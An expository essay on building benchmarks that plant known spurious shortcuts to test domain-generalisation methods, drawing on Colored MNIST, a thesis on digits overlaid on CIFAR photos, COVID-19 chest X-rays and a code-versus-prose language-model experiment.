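Tissue slides and satellite images are largely new to pretrained networks, but a low score on them does not show why a model failed. If a benchmark's makers build a known cause of failure into the data, they can check whether an algorithm avoids that failure. Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious each do part of this, but a complete design takes eight steps.

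### From the failure to the score

1. Name the failure. A model can lose accuracy on a new domain for several reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for another. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a small classifier and divide its test error into four parts. Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of training images. A new classifier fitted to the same features with test labels is wrong on 8% of test images, one fitted to training and test domains together is wrong on 12%, and the original classifier is wrong on 40%. The parts are then 5, 3, 4 and 28 points. The 28 points mean that the features were good enough but training picked the wrong classifier. On Colored MNIST, Galstyan and colleagues found that most algorithms made the features alike only across the training domains. On Camelyon17,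 making the features more alike went along with worse features for the unseen hospitals.

2. Make the shortcut easier to learn than the stable feature, or more predictive. Otherwise ERM has little reason to rely on it. Colored MNIST makes colour more predictive by flipping labels. *SpurBreast* (2025), a collection of breast MRI scans, shows how much ease matters. With ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery as the shortcut, test accuracy stayed above 70%. With the scanner's magnetic field strength or the vertical alignment as the shortcut, accuracy was almost perfect in validation and about 50% at test. An easy shortcut can also survive more exceptions. In the theory of *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), a weak shortcut causes the same damage as a strong one only if far fewer training examples contradict it.

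3. Check that ERM fails when the shortcut reverses. ERM needs a good backbone and as much tuning as its rivals, or the failure may only reflect poor training. The training domains need a check too, because one domain with the reversed relation can remove the reason to fail, as Salaudeen and Koyejo found on Colored MNIST. The split should also be well-specified, so a varied set of models should not show a strong accuracy line. That can take many models: for Camelyon17, Salaudeen and colleagues needed about 610 before one more changed the correlation by less than 1%.

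4. Show that the task is solvable. A reference model, trained without the shortcut but with the same network and amount of data, gives a ceiling. If the reference fails as well, the task is too hard and a tie between algorithms is no evidence about shortcuts. The ceiling also puts gains in proportion, since a rise from 50% to 60% is large if the reference reaches 65% and small if it reaches 95%. *SpurBreast* includes data without planted shortcuts for this purpose, and accuracy on them hardly fell between validation and test.

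5. Vary the shortcut's strength in graded steps. Every method may fail when the shortcut is very strong and succeed when it is very weak, so a benchmark with one level can produce a tie by accident. The steps also help to establish the cause. If accuracy on the reversed test set falls as the shortcut gets easier while everything else stays the same, the shortcut is very probably responsible.

6. Fix a model-selection rule that does not leak the answer. Validation images that contain the training shortcut favour models that use it, as on Colored MNIST, while validation images with the shortcut reversed reveal what to avoid. One way out is to tune every method on a different planted shortcut, such as a coloured border, and freeze the settings before the real test. Every method should get the same number of attempts. Oracle selection can have a separate column, to show whether the search produced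 a good model at all.

7. Report worst-group accuracy and a score for each split. Fay et al. (2025), in *MIMM-X*, planted correlations of 90% in chest X-rays and scored their models on three test sets: one with the same correlations, one with inverted correlations and one with none. A model that followed a planted shortcut and nothing else would score about 90%, 10% and 50%. Its average is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. Averages over several datasets have a similar weakness, and Stanford HAI lists a warning about them among the audit's recommendations.

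8. Keep some failures hidden from the designers of methods. Once everyone knows that the shortcut is colour, converting the images to grey solves the problem without any advance in domain generalisation. The makers can publish one or two shortcuts for development and run submitted code on others. The advice of Yu and colleagues to test each model on several hidden domains serves a similar purpose.

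### Black digits on photographs

A small dataset from Delft University of Technology follows several of these steps. Hidayat (2026) built it for a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, by cutting the shapes of MNIST digits out of small CIFAR-10 photos, which leaves a black digit on a natural background. Each of the ten digits has its own set of $N$ photos. In training, for example, every 3 appears on one of the photos for 3, so a network can get the label right by recognising the photo and ignoring the digit.

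The background predicts the label perfectly at every level of difficulty. What changes is the effort of learning it, because a network has ten photos to memorise when $N=1$ and 640 when $N=64$. Hidayat used seven levels, doubling $N$ each time, and four kinds of test image:

| Test images | Background | What the score isolates |
|---|---|---|
| correlated | a training photo for the right digit | whether the network learned the training task |
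| shuffled | a training photo, usually for another digit | reliance on the shortcut |
| new backgrounds | a photo absent from training | loss of the shortcut and an unfamiliar background together |
| digit only | none | whether the digits are readable by themselves |

For the last row, Hidayat trained a separate network on digits without photos. It reached about 94%, so low scores elsewhere don't come from unreadable digits.

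The thesis examines whether an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks with different random starts, relies less on the shortcut than a single network does. The networks are LeNets, a small type with about 62,000 parameters. The table gives their accuracy.

| Photos per digit | Test images | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | shuffled | 37.5 | 42.1 |
| 4 | new backgrounds | 45.7 | 67.6 |
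| 8 | shuffled | 71.3 | 88.4 |

With four photos per digit, the ensemble gains 22 points on new backgrounds but only 5 on shuffled ones, so testing on new backgrounds alone would overstate how well ensembles overcome this shortcut. When a digit appears on a photo that the eight networks associate with another digit, they tend to make the same mistake, which averaging cannot correct. On an unfamiliar photo, their mistakes probably differ more and partly cancel.

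Hidayat also measured how often the prediction on a shuffled image is the digit that the photo belongs to. With eight photos per digit, this follow rate was 26.9% for one network and 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's follow rate and accuracy sum to 104.7%, so on some shuffled images the photo must still belong to the right digit. A random shuffle of ten digits leaves one in place on average. If Hidayat's shuffle was random, even a perfect digit classifier would have a follow rate of about 10%. In that case, the ensemble reduced the excess over 10% from about 17 points to 6. A shuffle that moves every digit would make the measure easier to interpret.

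The graded steps are essential. When $N$ is very small, the follow rate is close to 100% and ensembles hardly help. From $N=32$ upwards, a single network is already above 91%. A benchmark that used only one photo per digit, or only 64, would have shown a near-tie between a single network and an ensemble, even though the ensemble is 17 points better at $N=8$.

The interesting range depends on the network. At $N=8$, two residual networks with 175,000 and 369,000 parameters scored 13.0% and 26.6% on shuffled images, far below LeNet's 71.3%. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more photos. The loss also matters. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy lowered a single LeNet's score by 33 points at $N=8$, about twice the ensemble's gain. The check that ERM fails is therefore valid only for the network and loss the benchmark's makers used, and they have to repeat it for others.

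Hidayat's thesis leaves out residual-network runs that scored below 90% on correlated images, a choice that would be risky in a public benchmark. This removed half of the smaller network's runs at $N=64$. The filter uses no shuffled images, so it doesn't leak test information. But a method that often fails to train is worse than one that trains reliably, so a benchmark should report the number of failed runs alongside the score.

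The dataset would need changing to test domain-generalisation algorithms, because it has only one training domain, in which the photo is always right, and IRM or CORAL would have nothing to compare. A variant could flip 20% of the labels, as Colored MNIST does with 25%, and then take the photo from the final label's set in 95% of images in one domain and 85% in another. With equal amounts of data from the two domains, the photo alone would be right 90% of the time and the digit at most 80%, so ERM's objective would favour the photo. If the test images used a shuffle that moves every digit, a model that relied on the photo would get almost everything wrong, while one that used the digit could still reach 80%.

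### How many repeats

The size of the built-in failure determines how many runs a comparison takes. If two methods have the same run-to-run standard deviation $s$, the number of repeats per method needed to detect a gap of $d$ is about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}.$$

The 16 is $2\,(1.96+0.84)^2$, rounded, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. A typical standard error in DomainBed was 0.5 points from three repeats, so $s=0.5\sqrt3\approx0.87$. To detect a one-point gap with that much noise, each method needs about 12 repeats, or 13 after correcting for estimating $s$ from so few runs.

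For a gap of ten points, the formula gives 0.12 repeats, but estimating the variance takes at least two runs per method, and preferably three. With three, a ten-point gap gives a $t$ of about 14, far above the threshold for significance.

However, a planted failure can increase the noise along with the gap. Hidayat's 17.1-point gain has a 95% interval from 8.4 to 26.8, even with 20 runs. If those runs were independent and the single networks and ensembles equally variable, $s$ would be about 15 points, and a ten-point gap would need 36 repeats. The results probably vary this much because, at intermediate difficulty, the model relies on the photo in some runs and on the digit in others. The runs are not fully independent, because they use five versions of the dataset with four random starts each, so adding versions would probably improve the estimate more than adding starts. A benchmark maker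 should therefore measure $s$ in a pilot at every level of difficulty before choosing the number of repeats.

Small images make repeat runs quick. Hidayat trained 3,710 networks in 17.1 hours on one laptop graphics card, or about 17 seconds per network. At that rate, training one network 36 more times would take about ten minutes.

### Natural experiments and the pandemic X-rays

Planted shortcuts are usually cleaner than those in real data. Researchers can instead use a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes how a shortcut relates to the label but not how the stable feature does. Chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic show why this approach is appealing and what work it requires.

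In some early training sets, images of COVID-19 patients came from one source and images of other patients from another. One of the researchers behind the COVID-19 study described in the introduction describes a perfect association between disease status and data source, according to Imaging Technology News. A model can use anything that differs between the sources, such as the lettering at the edge of an X-ray, as a shortcut. Such shortcuts arose naturally, in data like that used by real developers. The association does not hold in images from other hospital systems, and the models did far worse on them.

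A new hospital system also brings different machines and patients, so the drop alone doesn't identify the cause. Hidayat's score on new backgrounds has a similar problem because it combines two changes. The researchers therefore altered the X-rays themselves. Physics World reports that they swapped the written text between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and found that the models' performance depended on the text. They also used generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, which typically fooled the models. Swapping the text in real X-rays serves the same purpose as shuffling the digits, because the lungs and the lettering are both familiar and only their pairing changes.

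In other experiments with COVID-19 X-rays, penalising features that identify the source dataset raised the AUC on unseen data by up to 0.13. Ignoring a shortcut can therefore improve results on this problem, which seems not to be true of many of the DomainBed datasets.

A natural experiment has no graded steps, and its makers must estimate the ceiling, for example by training a model on images from the new hospital. Comparing X-rays from one hospital before and during the outbreak would keep more constant, since the machines stay mostly the same while the reasons for taking an X-ray change. Fay et al. combined planted and natural shortcuts. In one experiment, they planted a correlation between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in real X-rays and left two other possible shortcuts at their natural frequencies. This keeps the data realistic, but a model that ignores sex may still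 rely on either of the other two.

### Spanish code and English prose

The same design works for text. Suppose a classifier must tell computer code from prose, but all the code in its training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. Sorting by language then fits the training data as well as sorting by content. Testing the classifier on English code and Spanish prose shows which rule it has learned.

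| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | training, labelled "code" | test |
| Prose | test | training, labelled "prose" |

When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on data like this, with code in Spanish and prose in English, it learned to classify texts by language. It then classified Spanish prose as code and English code as prose. Language and text type both predict the class perfectly in training, so the outcome must depend on which one is easier for the model to learn.

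The researchers repeated the test with 37 features of text, including capital letters, emotional tone and false statements, and gave each a strength score. In 92% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the fine-tuned model followed the feature with the higher score. A benchmark maker could use such scores to build graded steps, by pairing the intended feature first with slightly stronger shortcuts, then with much stronger ones. They could also weaken a shortcut by adding counterexamples, such as some English code with the right label. In these experiments, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not on their share of the training data.

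Text benchmarks also need a separate score for each combination of features. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. A model that always answers "code" is right on all the English code and wrong on all the Spanish prose. Its average of 50% could be mistaken for partial reliance on both features, although it uses neither.

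### Objections to built-in failures

Naming the intended distinction, code versus prose, in the instruction was enough to make the fine-tuned model follow it. This points to a common objection that tests with planted shortcuts favour methods that are given information about the shortcut. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO uses the background labels and ERM does not, so GroupDRO's lead over ERM partly reflects the value of those labels.

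A fair comparison gives every method the same information, including ERM, which can use it to balance the groups, for example. Designers may also adapt a method to a shortcut they have read about, which is harder to notice, and keeping shortcuts hidden helps against this. Methods without extra information can also do well on planted failures. Hidayat's ensembles gained 17 points without any labels for the backgrounds. A method still deserves credit for exploiting information that its users have, such as which scanner produced an image, which a hospital usually knows.

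Success on one planted failure may also not carry over to another. A method that ignores background photos when classifying digits may still rely on chest tubes when classifying X-rays. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a finite dataset cannot represent a general ability such as visual understanding.

Hidayat's results show that a method can succeed in only a narrow range of settings. On shuffled images, the largest gain from LeNet ensembles was 17.1 points with squared error, at $N=8$, but only 5.3 with cross-entropy, at $N=16$. For pairs of the smaller residual network, it was 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero, though this smaller gain may partly reflect using two networks rather than eight.

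This is a good reason to limit the claim, but a weak one to give up the test. Raji and colleagues object to claims of generality but do not deny that benchmarks are useful. They contrast such claims with the older practice of building shared tests for tightly scoped tasks such as speech recognition. The claim that a method avoids a background shortcut when the shortcut's strength differs between two training domains is similarly limited. Finding out whether the success extends further requires experiments with several unlike shortcuts, some of them hidden and at least one of them natural. The results can be checked against Bell and colleagues' requirement that similar benchmarks agree. Failure is also informative, because if a method cannot remove one strong shortcut under favourable conditions, there is little reason to trust it with hundreds of faint ones.

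The last objection is that strong reversals may be rare in use, so a method that wins on them could be worse for most users. A planted failure cannot measure how often reversals happen, but it can measure both sides of the trade. If a method costs $c$ points where the shortcut holds and gains $g$ points where it reverses, it has the higher average when the share of reversals is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

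In the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRM lost about 17 points on the training domains and gained about 50 on the reversed one. It would be the better choice on average only if more than a quarter of deployments reversed the shortcut. For a method with the same gain but a one-point drop, that threshold would be only 2%. If a benchmark publishes both numbers, users can apply their own estimate of how common reversals are, and designers have a reason to reduce the drop on the training domains.

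The average is also the wrong measure for groups where the shortcut reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues report that, among the chest X-rays selected by OODSelect, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest around the heart).
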